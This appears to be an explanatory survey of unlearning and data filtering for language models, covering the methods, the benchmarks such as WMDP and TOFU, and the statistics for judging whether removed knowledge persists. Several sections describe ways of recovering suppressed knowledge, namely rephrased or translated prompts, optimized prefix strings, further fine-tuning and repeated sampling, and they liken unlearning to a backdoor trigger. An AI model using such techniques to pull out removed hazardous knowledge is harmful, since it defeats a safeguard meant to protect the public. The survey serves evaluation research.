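# Testing whether removed knowledge stays removed when prompts lack the usual cues

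## What capability removal is and how it is usually tested

Capability removal is any attempt to make a language model lack a given body of knowledge or skill. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and in doing so it absorbs much of what the text is about. Developers would rather models not learn some of this, such as private details about individuals, the wording of copyrighted books, and technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. They can try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the material, or data filtering, which means removing the material from the training data before training begins.

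Unlearning first drew attention as a way to comply with privacy law, particularly the European right to have one's personal data erased. Removing dangerous knowledge became a goal later, as models grew more capable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes three warnings that leading developers published in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the next few months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices do harm. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. These statements concern how much a model might help an attacker, not how to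 remove the knowledge or check that it is gone. Most of the public experiments on removal come from universities, nonprofit groups and the UK AI Security Institute, and they use downloadable models of at most about 70 billion parameters. Their results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

In refusal training, the usual safeguard against misuse, developers show the model many harmful requests together with replies that decline them, until it declines such requests by itself. The knowledge stays in the model, so a user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusal, can still get the answer. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbreak yields nothing useful if the model lacks the knowledge. But removal affects every user, so a virologist or a security engineer loses the same answers as an attacker. Li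 and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep an unrestricted version for approved users.

### How the main methods work

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text: a forget set, which is the material the model should lose, and a retain set, which is the material it should keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as a sum for the trainer to minimize:

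forget loss + λ × retain loss

A loss is a number that falls as the model's behavior gets closer to what the trainer wants. λ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of those adjustments to make the forget set less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it has no natural stopping point. The adjustments stay about as strong on examples that the model can no longer predict, so general ability soon drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

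Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO) as a remedy. It adapts preference training, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, by treating each forget-set answer as the worse one and leaving out the better one. If *p* is the answer's probability under the model in training and *p₀* its probability under the original model, the loss is (2/β) · log(1 + (*p*/*p₀*)^β), averaged over the forget set, where β is a constant the trainer picks. As *p* falls far below *p₀*, the push to lower it further weakens, so the collapse happens much more slowly.

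Li and colleagues' method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), changes the model's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer as it processes text. On forget-set text, the loss is the squared distance between the activations at one chosen layer and a fixed random direction scaled up by a constant. On retain-set text, it is the squared distance between the activations and those of the original model. Later layers then process forget-set text poorly but process other text much as before.

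Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, wanted a model that still writes fluently when the erased subject comes up. Their method, erasure of language memory (ELM), compares how probable each next word is when a prefix attributes the text to an expert and when it attributes the text to a novice. Training then makes words that fit the novice more likely and words that fit the expert less likely. Fan and colleagues class ELM with methods that train a model to reply "I don't know", so removal and refusal are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition.

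Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), also works on activations. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original model's, which interrupts the processing that would have led to a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues designed it as an alternative to refusal training for all kinds of harmful output, and other researchers have since used it to suppress particular bodies of knowledge.

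Data filtering needs no forget loss, because the model is never trained on the material. A filter can discard documents by keyword, or pass the suspicious ones to a trained classifier, as O'Brien and colleagues did before training their models from scratch. Applying the method to an existing model requires retraining it from the beginning. Li and colleagues add that someone who can train the finished model further may still teach it the missing material.

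### One test from forget set to score

Later work has followed the design of the experiment in which Li and colleagues introduced RMU. Their forget set for biology consisted of the PubMed research papers that had been used as sources for the test questions. The retain set was Wikitext, which is general encyclopedia text. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small downloadable chat model, and changed parameters in only three of its layers. They did not train on the test questions themselves, because they wanted a method that generalizes from a limited sample of the subject.

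They then tested the model on 1,273 biology questions with four options each. In this kind of test, a standard program reads the probability the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and counts the item as correct if the right letter has the highest probability. The model does not write an answer. Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards, not far above the chance level of 25%.

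A low score alone would prove little, since a broken model also scores at chance. Li and colleagues therefore ran the model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, where accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy fell much more in some subjects. It dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which covers introductory material that nobody meant to remove, and from 65% to 45% on computer security (the model had also unlearned cybersecurity). Accuracy on chemistry, which Li and colleagues had not targeted, stayed at 45.8%.

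### Four benchmarks

The test questions in that experiment come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (The first release had 4,157, a number that some later papers repeat.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The benchmark is a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers. The writers therefore kept to knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of dangerous knowledge, and removed whatever the experts flagged as sensitive. WMDP is the only one of the four main benchmarks that deals with hazardous subjects, and it tests them only indirectly.

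The other three use harmless knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. The experimenter trains a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them (the forget set). Because the authors exist nowhere else, the experimenter can also train a reference model that never saw the forget set and compare the two models. A researcher working with WMDP has no such model unless someone trains one from scratch on filtered data.

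*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by privacy and copyright concerns and uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. Two of its six criteria test whether knowledge has gone. One gives the model the start of a passage to continue, and the other uses open questions about the content. The remaining four cover traces that reveal what was in the training data, general usefulness, the size of the forget set, and repeated requests for removal.

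*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as removal targets because most models already hold facts about them. Whoever runs the removal is given only the target's name, with no forget set. The benchmark has 13,131 test prompts: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions, and 6,984 questions altered in one of nine ways. Jin and colleagues included the altered questions because, in their view, earlier benchmarks used only multiple-choice or question-answer formats.

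| Benchmark | Material to remove | Form of the test | Hazardous subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Biology, cybersecurity, chemistry | Four-option questions | Yes, by proxy |
| TOFU | Invented authors | Open questions that name the author | No |
| MUSE | News articles, Harry Potter novels | Passages to continue, open questions | No |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | Gaps to fill, open questions, altered questions | No |

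Results on one benchmark may not hold on another. In TOFU and MUSE, the experimenter trains the material into the model and then removes it, whereas a model tested on WMDP learned its biology during ordinary training. Fan and colleagues found that the extra training makes a model worse at following instructions even before any unlearning. The knowledge may also be stored differently, because a model learns about each TOFU author from only 20 question-answer pairs, while it may have seen a fact of biology in hundreds of documents, each worded differently.

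Researchers nevertheless rely heavily on two of the four. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" of the field. For hazardous knowledge, researchers usually use WMDP. Fan and colleagues surveyed twelve unlearning methods and list seven that had been tested on WMDP, all using multiple-choice accuracy to measure forgetting. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measured removal by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and used MMLU to measure what the model should keep. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, point out that most tests consist of a single question and a single reply.

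### What a typical item looks like

A WMDP item has a recognizable look, and an invented one on a harmless subject can show it. Suppose that a model has learned about a fictional poet, Marit Oduya, and that someone has then removed the knowledge. A test in the usual style would run like this:

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about prosody.
>
> Which stanzaic form does Marit Oduya employ in the elegiac sequence *The Salt Ledger*?
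>
> A. Terza rima
>
> B. Ottava rima
>
> C. Rhyme royal
>
> D. Spenserian stanza
>
> Answer:

Besides the question itself, this prompt has five contextual cues, which are features that usually accompany the removed knowledge. It is in English. It uses technical terms from its subject ("stanzaic", "elegiac", the names of the forms). A heading names the subject. Four answer options follow, including the right one. The prompt is also a single direct question, with no other task around it. The other benchmarks have only some of these cues. TOFU, for example, has no lettered options in its questions about invented authors, but Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question, and a name can also work as a cue.

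Here is a prompt that needs the same piece of knowledge:

> Une amie met en musique les poèmes de deuil de Marit Oduya, ceux du *Registre du sel*. Sa mélodie recommence à chaque strophe. Aide-la à prévoir combien de vers la mélodie doit couvrir.

In English, the prompt is: a friend is setting Marit Oduya's poems of mourning to music, and her tune starts again with each verse; help her plan how many lines the tune must cover. The answer is seven, because the poems are in rhyme royal, which has seven-line stanzas. The prompt has none of the five cues, but it keeps the poet's name to identify the poems. A prompt that needs the removed knowledge but lacks one or more of its usual cues is an atypical-context prompt. This one is also slightly harder than the quiz item, because the model has to know how long a stanza of rhyme royal is and cannot guess from a list.

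The way these methods are trained gives some reason to think that the cues matter. In the biology experiment, RMU was trained to disrupt activations on English research papers full of technical terms, and ELM was trained on extracts from the same collection of papers. A keyword filter catches documents that contain the keywords, so it may miss a text that covers the same material in everyday words or in another language. None of this training directly covers a request from a composer's friend. Maini and colleagues warned at the outset that an unlearning method might change the output only for queries close to a particular one, and so create a "false promise of unlearning".

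The standard test, however, provides some evidence that removal carries over to forms of text absent from the forget set. Li and colleagues trained on scientific prose and tested with quiz questions, and the score still fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. But the language and much of the vocabulary stayed the same, and the carry-over may have depended on them.

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score on WMDP likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. That conclusion holds if the knowledge has left the model. If the model still has the knowledge and the usual cues merely keep it out of the answers, the same 31.2% would show only that the model answers poorly when those cues are present. It therefore matters whether a low score on typical items predicts a low score when the language, wording, format or setting changes.

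## How to read a score after removal

To test whether removed knowledge stays removed when prompts lack the usual cues, an experimenter needs at least two scores, one on typical items and one on altered items. In either case, a raw percentage is a poor measure of what the model knows, because it also reflects lucky guesses and missing answers, and the experimenter's choices can raise or lower it.

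### Correcting for chance

Suppose a quiz has 100 four-option questions about Marit Oduya, the invented poet. A model knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60. About 15 of the guesses turn out right, so it scores 55%. Chance correction works back from the score to the share of answers the model knew:

(score − 0.25) / 0.75

Here that is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, which matches the 40 answers it knew. The correction lowers low scores the most. In Li and colleagues' biology experiment, the score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, which looks as if half of the knowledge survived. After correction, the score fell from 51.6% to 8.3%, which leaves about a sixth.

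The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among four letters. In practice, a model may rule out two of the options, and the wording of the options reveals the answer to some questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the WMDP biology questions that three models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. Their models trained on filtered data still scored 34 to 35% on these, against 43.2% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Some of that may be real knowledge that the filter missed or that the models could infer from ordinary biology. Either way, 25% is too low a baseline for this test.

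### Questions the model does not answer

A model can also decline a question or reply with gibberish. If the experimenter counts such replies as wrong, the score is a product:

accuracy = answer rate × accuracy when answered

Suppose the model answers only 20 of the 100 Oduya questions and gets 15 of them right. Its accuracy is 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, even though three-quarters of its answers were correct. So a score far below 25% mostly shows that the model has stopped answering, and it may still know many of the answers. The standard program hides the missing answers because it picks one of the four letters even when some other word is far more probable than any of them.

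Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) report both accuracies in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. They tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, another small chat model, after unlearning with RMU or LLMU. LLMU uses gradient ascent while keeping the model's output on other text close to the original's. They asked the questions in 42 altered forms and reported the highest accuracy among them. The table gives their results on WMDP biology, with answer rates calculated by division.

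| Model and method | Accuracy, typical form | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered | Accuracy, best altered form | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% | 21.3% | 70% | 30.4% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% | 27% | 68.9% | 25.4% | 76% | 33.3% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 91% | 32.1% |

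Doshi and Cooper Stickland describe the first row as a rise of 1,150%. Most of that rise came from the model answering more questions, about 980 instead of about 64. But it got nearly half of those 980 right, far more than it would have by guessing, so it still had a good deal of knowledge that the typical form did not reveal. Accuracy doubled for Llama with RMU, but when it answered, it was right only about 30% of the time in both forms. The altered form made it answer more often, and there is little sign that it had more knowledge than the low score suggested.

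Accuracy when answered can mislead because the model may answer only the easier questions. The 59.4% comes from 5% of the quiz and can't be taken as the model's accuracy on the rest. For the models they trained themselves, Doshi and Cooper Stickland kept adjusting until overall accuracy fell below 20%. A model that guessed at all 1,273 questions would almost never score that low, so the rule favored models that had stopped answering. They also left out the heading that names the subject, because that contextual cue made the models more likely to refuse.

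### Residual access

Chance is a poor baseline for another reason: an open question has no fixed chance level. A reference model supplies a baseline for any kind of prompt. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, use one in a benchmark that covers 174 pairings of language and script. They define residual access as

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

where p is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The unlearned model is U, the reference model is O (they call it an oracle), and the original model is FT, for fine-tuned. To get p, the experimenter feeds the model the question and then the right answer piece by piece, and records how probable each piece was. The model never has to write anything, so a refusal does not count as a zero.

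Suppose the right answers about Oduya have a probability of 0.85 under the original model, 0.05 under the reference model and 0.25 under the unlearned model. Then R = (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The unlearned model keeps a quarter of the original model's advantage over the reference model, which never read about her. R is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model matches the reference.

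All three probabilities have to come from the same prompts. If the composer request is harder for every model in French, the original model's probability might be only 0.45. With the reference still at 0.05 and the unlearned model still at 0.25, R is now 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The unlearned model's probability is unchanged, but the share of the available knowledge that remains accessible has doubled. If a prompt is so hard that the original barely outperforms the reference, R becomes unstable. With the original at 0.08 and the reference at 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the unlearned model's probability changes R by about 0.33.

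R can also fall below zero. One method in Skow and colleagues' tests removed 110.5% of the advantage on average when both question and answer were in a language other than the one used for unlearning. This made the right answer less likely than it is for a model that never learned it. An average over many prompts can therefore hide leaks, because negative values on some prompts can cancel positive values on others. An R of 0.25 might mean that every fact is weaker or that a quarter of the facts are intact, which would probably be worse for dangerous knowledge.

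The same idea works with accuracy. Suppose an unlearned version of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scores 36% on the 868 questions. Corrected for chance, its score is 14.7%, against 24.3% for the original, which would mean 60% of the knowledge is left. If the baseline is instead a filtered model's score of 34.7%, about 15% is left. The second figure is more believable, but most systems have no filtered counterpart.

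### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Suppose method A leaves R = 0.30 on typical prompts and 0.45 on atypical ones, while method B leaves 0.02 and 0.20. B looks more robust to a change of cues, but perhaps only because the experimenter ran it for longer. A might have done as well with the same effort.

Skow and colleagues deal with this by saving the model at short intervals during unlearning. They use the first saved version that has closed at least 95% of the gap between original and reference, averaged over the languages used for unlearning, with at least 90% closed in each. In the Oduya example the gap is 0.80, so they would stop once the probability had fallen from 0.85 to 0.09. They argue that without such a rule, a method can look effective because it has gone so far that the model produces gibberish, or look gentle because it has removed hardly any knowledge.

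The alternative is to compare methods at a matched level of performance on other material. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, blend each unlearned model with the original by averaging their parameters, (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned. They pick the largest α that preserves nearly all of the performance on other material and compare how much of the forget set remains. They measure this by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. A model that needs the first two words of a ten-word answer to complete the rest has an extraction strength of 0.8.

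Before blending, gradient ascent had removed more than NPO, but it had also ruined the retained knowledge. After blending, with Llama-2-7B and 5% of the TOFU authors to forget, gradient ascent left a strength of 0.70 (down from 0.77) and NPO left 0.11. With only 1% of the authors to forget, gradient ascent removed more, leaving 0.13 compared with 0.25 for NPO. So even a fair comparison may not hold for a forget set of a different size.

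To compare removal methods on atypical prompts, it makes more sense to match them on how much they forget on typical prompts. A difference in their scores on the atypical prompts then reflects how far each method's effect carries over. This comparison doesn't measure the damage each method did elsewhere, which needs its own test.

### The best of many variants

An experimenter who tries many altered forms and reports the best one will get a higher number even if the model is only guessing. The size of the effect depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the model's true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that are either right or wrong:

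standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n the number of questions. At chance on 868 questions this is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 868), or about 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle. A model that knows nothing would therefore average about 27.7% on its best of 20 variants. With 100 questions the standard error is 4.3 points, and the best of 20 averages about 33%. A reader who saw only the 33% might well take it for surviving knowledge.

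The same doubt applies to Doshi and Cooper Stickland's best score out of 42 variants. If the variants were independent, a model that guessed on all 1,273 questions would get a best score of about 27.6% on average. Llama with LLMU scored 37.4%, far above that level. Zephyr with LLMU scored 25.4%, which is below it but still counts as a 37% gain over the typical form. Only Zephyr's accuracy on the questions it answered, 33.3%, suggests anything beyond guessing.

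These figures overstate the effect when the variants reword the same questions, as they usually do. A model that happens to favour the right letter on one wording of a question will often favour it on the next, so the variants' scores rise and fall together and the best one stands out less. If every pair of variants has a correlation of ρ, the expected gap between the best score and the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best of 20 variants scores 26.9% on average with 868 questions and 30.7% with 100.

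Pooling 20 rewordings of each of 100 questions as if they were 2,000 independent questions makes the result look too precise. Miller recommends treating all versions of one question as a cluster. On a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 problems in several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

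An experimenter who asks the same questions in typical and atypical form can compare the scores question by question, which cancels much of the noise. With 868 questions, accuracy at chance, and a correlation of 0.5 between scores on the two forms, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for two unrelated sets of questions.

### Many answers to one prompt

Most tests with open questions use greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next piece of text and so gives the same reply every time. Deployed chatbots usually draw the next piece at random according to its probability, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, showed that models that passed a greedy test leaked the removed material when sampled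 repeatedly. They also calculated how likely a leak could still be when none appears in the sample. If 100 sampled answers contain no leak, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a leak in the next answer is below 3%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a single measure. They give every answer a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the removed fact it contains. Leak@k is the expected highest score among k answers to the same prompt. To estimate it they draw more answers than they need (200 per prompt) and average over all possible groups of k. When c of n answers leak and the rest do not, the estimate is

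1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the model gives four answers about *The Salt Ledger* and one of them names rhyme royal. There are six ways to pick two of the four, and three of the pairs include the leak, so leak@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The measure climbs fast. A fact that turns up in one answer out of 20 has a leak@1 of 5% and a leak@128 of 99.9%.

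In their test on TOFU, a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows some of the results for a small Llama model under free sampling. Residual access is calculated here from the leak scores instead of the probabilities.

| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 | R at 1 | R at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 | 0 |
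| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −1.41 | −2.20 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the reference model, which was never trained on the authors in the test questions, still "leaks" 62% of the time within 128 tries. Some answers, such as an author's field, are easy to guess by luck. Errors by the judge also add up. If it wrongly accepted one answer in a hundred, independently each time, that alone would give a leak@128 of 72%. Most of NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 is therefore not evidence of surviving knowledge. The part above the reference model's score is evidence, and it grows with more tries.

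RULE samples answers during unlearning and adds those that leak removed knowledge to the forget set. The paper that introduces RULE presents its near-zero leakage as a success, but a model with no knowledge would score far higher, so RULE seems to have taught the model to avoid the right answers.

The sampling settings make a large difference. When Reisizadeh and colleagues allowed only the most probable next tokens, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat as k grew. On WMDP, the NPO model scored 26% however many answers they drew. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, so here too the score was low because the model had stopped answering.

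A high leak@128 matters more when the secret is one that a user can check. Someone trying to open a safe can test 128 candidate codes. A user who asks about Oduya's stanza form and gets several different answers can't tell which is right unless the right one comes up more often than the others.

### When the test teaches the model

A rewritten prompt can also contain part of the answer. Suppose someone rewords the quiz item as "Which seven-line stanza does Marit Oduya use in *The Salt Ledger*?" Only one of the four options has seven lines, so a model with no knowledge of her can get it right. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) scores each model by its highest accuracy over several kinds of attack, and it dropped one automated prompt writer because the prompts it produced leaked clues or answers.

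Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that this happens in much of the evidence against unlearning. They look at two strong tests. In one, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further, often on harmless text, and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. In the other, a program searches for a string that brings the answers back when placed before the question.

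To examine the further training, they used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, so its training data could not have included the invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on held-out questions. Accuracy rose significantly, though the model had no removed knowledge to recover. The questions evidently share patterns, so training on some helps with others. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for returning knowledge.

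One argument against testing an unlearned model by searching for a string that restores its accuracy is that the string itself could contain the answers. An earlier study used a string of 100 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so that many right answers amount to 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, enough in principle to hold the answers. But the study tuned its string on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the string could have come to contain answers to the other 1,290.

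Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP test until it memorized the test, then used seven questions to find a string that worked well on that model. When they placed the string before the questions for the ordinary Llama model, without this training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a string can inject knowledge. But the string might equally have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew, since no knowledge had been removed from it. Testing the string on a reference model that lacks the biology knowledge would have distinguished the two explanations.

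They also found that the result depends on how the tester reads the answer. With an optimized string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took its most probable letter and 26.3% when they checked its written answer. The two scores have different chance levels, because a written guess is right much less often than a guess among four letters. Even so, the string helped little with written answers, so it may have restored the ability to pick a letter more than the knowledge.

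Feng and colleagues ask testers to add as little information as possible and to test models in the ways people will actually use them. In practice, this means stating how much information a test could have added and reporting leakage in several answer formats. They also recommend memorization tests as a high bar. A model that still reproduces a training passage from a much shorter prompt has clearly not forgotten it, but a failure to reproduce the passage doesn't show whether the model has forgotten it.

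Rewording or translating a question adds far less to a prompt than a hundred optimized tokens do, so their criticism applies less strongly to atypical-context prompts. It still applies to clues like "seven-line", which giving the same prompt to a reference model can reveal. Suppose that with this clue the right answer has a probability of 0.95 under the original model, 0.90 under the reference model and 0.91 under the unlearned model. The reference model's 0.90 shows that the prompt gives the answer away, and R is only 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20, even though 0.91 on its own looks like a complete failure of removal.

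## Whether the knowledge is erased or held back

Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a model, which then scores at chance on the quiz about Marit Oduya. Three hypotheses would explain the score.

Unlearning may erase the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure strictly. A fact is erased if the model's parameters after unlearning would have been the same had the fact been different, apart from the randomness of training. If Oduya had written in ottava rima instead of rhyme royal, nobody could tell from the unlearned model. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the model's parameters before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from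 the model's other knowledge.

The knowledge may instead be suppressed everywhere, so that the parameters still hold it but no ordinary prompt brings it out. Or the suppression may be cue-bound, meaning the model fails only when the prompt has the usual contextual cues. The French request about setting Oduya's poems to music would then still get the right number of lines.

| Hypothesis | Typical prompts | Atypical prompts | Further training on other facts |
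|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No better than the reference model | No better than the reference model | Helps no more than it helps the reference model |
| Suppressed everywhere | Low score | Low score | Removed facts return |
| Cue-bound suppression | Low score | Better than the reference model | Removed facts return |

The last column specifies "other facts" because training on the tested facts would teach them again. Typical prompts can't distinguish the hypotheses. Atypical prompts can reveal cue-bound suppression, and further training can reveal suppression of either kind. A real model may also have some facts erased and others suppressed. An atypical prompt may keep the cue that triggers suppression, such as the poet's name, so a low score on it doesn't rule out cue-bound suppression.

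### Why a narrow forget set could leave the knowledge in place

Unlearning adjusts the parameters until the forget loss is low on the forget set. Deleting the facts would achieve that, but making the model process text badly whenever it resembles the forget set would lower the loss equally. The retain loss may favor the second change, because it penalizes any difference in how the model handles other text. In Li and colleagues' biology experiment, a question in everyday words would look more like the encyclopedia articles in the retain set than the research papers in the forget set, so the training may have protected the processing that would answer it.

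Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how well unlearning with one form of text carries over to others. They trained a model to reply "I don't know" to plain questions about famous people. The probability of the right answer fell by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on running text carried over better, with a fall of 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues explain the remaining gap by noting that training made the words of the answer improbable, whereas the right reply to a multiple-choice question is a letter. In Oduya's case, training would make "rhyme royal" improbable after her name without affecting the letter C.

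Chance explains some of the gap, since a model that has lost a fact still picks the right letter about a quarter of the time. But a fall in accuracy from, say, 70% to 25% would be a 64% reduction, and the model trained to say "I don't know" showed a much smaller reduction on multiple choice.

How far unlearning extends beyond the forget set also depends on the method. Deeb and Roger found that RMU did better than gradient ascent when the forget set covered the right subject but didn't necessarily contain the tested facts. Gradient ascent did best when the forget set and the test were both multiple-choice. RMU may therefore generalize further from a narrow forget set, which would fit its low WMDP score after training on scientific prose.

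### Which words of the prompt lead to the answer

If suppression depends on cues, unlearning should change how the model responds to particular words in a prompt. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, built a tool called UNPACT to measure this. It deletes one token of the prompt at a time and recalculates how probable the answer is:

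C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y)

x is the prompt, xᵢ is one of its tokens, y is the answer, and LP is the logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. C is the token's contribution. Suppose "rhyme royal" has an LP of −0.2 given the full question about Oduya, and −3.2 when her name is deleted. The name then contributes 3.0. If deleting "the" lowers LP only to −0.25, "the" contributes 0.05. A negative contribution means the token makes the answer less probable.

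The key tokens are those with the largest positive contributions. To find them, UNPACT rescales the positive contributions and keeps the tokens above a cut-off of 0.22. If fewer than 24% of the prompt's tokens have a positive contribution, it keeps all of those. Zhang and colleagues then compare the key tokens before and after unlearning. They say that the model has kept a "correct focus" if

shared key tokens / √(number before × number after) > 0.5

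If the key tokens were "Oduya" and "stanzaic" before unlearning and only "Oduya" afterwards, the value is 1/√2 = 0.71, which counts as correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using material from BBC news, the Harry Potter novels and WMDP biology. After unlearning, they sorted the questions by whether the model still answered correctly. On news, the model focused on the keywords that support the right answer for 69.6% of the answers it had retained and 35.4% of those it had forgotten. The figures were 49.6% and 28.2% for the novels, and 24.3% and 18.0% for WMDP. They conclude that unlearning works by disrupting this focus.

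The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. UNPACT calculates contributions for whatever answer the model gives, so for a forgotten fact it compares the tokens that once supported "rhyme royal" with those that now support, say, "ottava rima". Different answers may well depend on different words, even in a model that has truly lost the fact. The comparison doesn't include a reference model without the knowledge, which would show how large the drop is in that case. Zhang and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for key tokens by how well they separated correct from incorrect answers, which probably widened the gap. On WMDP, the focus was wrong for three-quarters of the answers that the model still got right, so correct focus can't have been essential there. They attribute this to the four answer options, which constrain the reply and make the question's keywords less important.

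Their other finding is more directly relevant to the three hypotheses. Drawing attention to the question's keywords recovered 51.2% of the forgotten news answers on average, compared with 33.8% for repeated sampling. Nobody had trained the models any further, so the recovered answers either came from knowledge that was still there or were lucky guesses. Some may have been lucky guesses, because Zhang and colleagues tried several versions of each prompt.

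### A trigger or a weakened cue

In Zhang and colleagues' account, a keyword no longer leads the model to the knowledge it used to, so the name "Oduya" no longer leads it to rhyme royal. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe almost the opposite effect, in which the keyword becomes a trigger that disrupts the answer. They compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden association that makes a model misbehave when a certain word appears. Training ties the words of the forget set to disrupted activations, and those words then cause the same disruption in any prompt. In their experiments, a single such word in a harmless question could spoil the answer.

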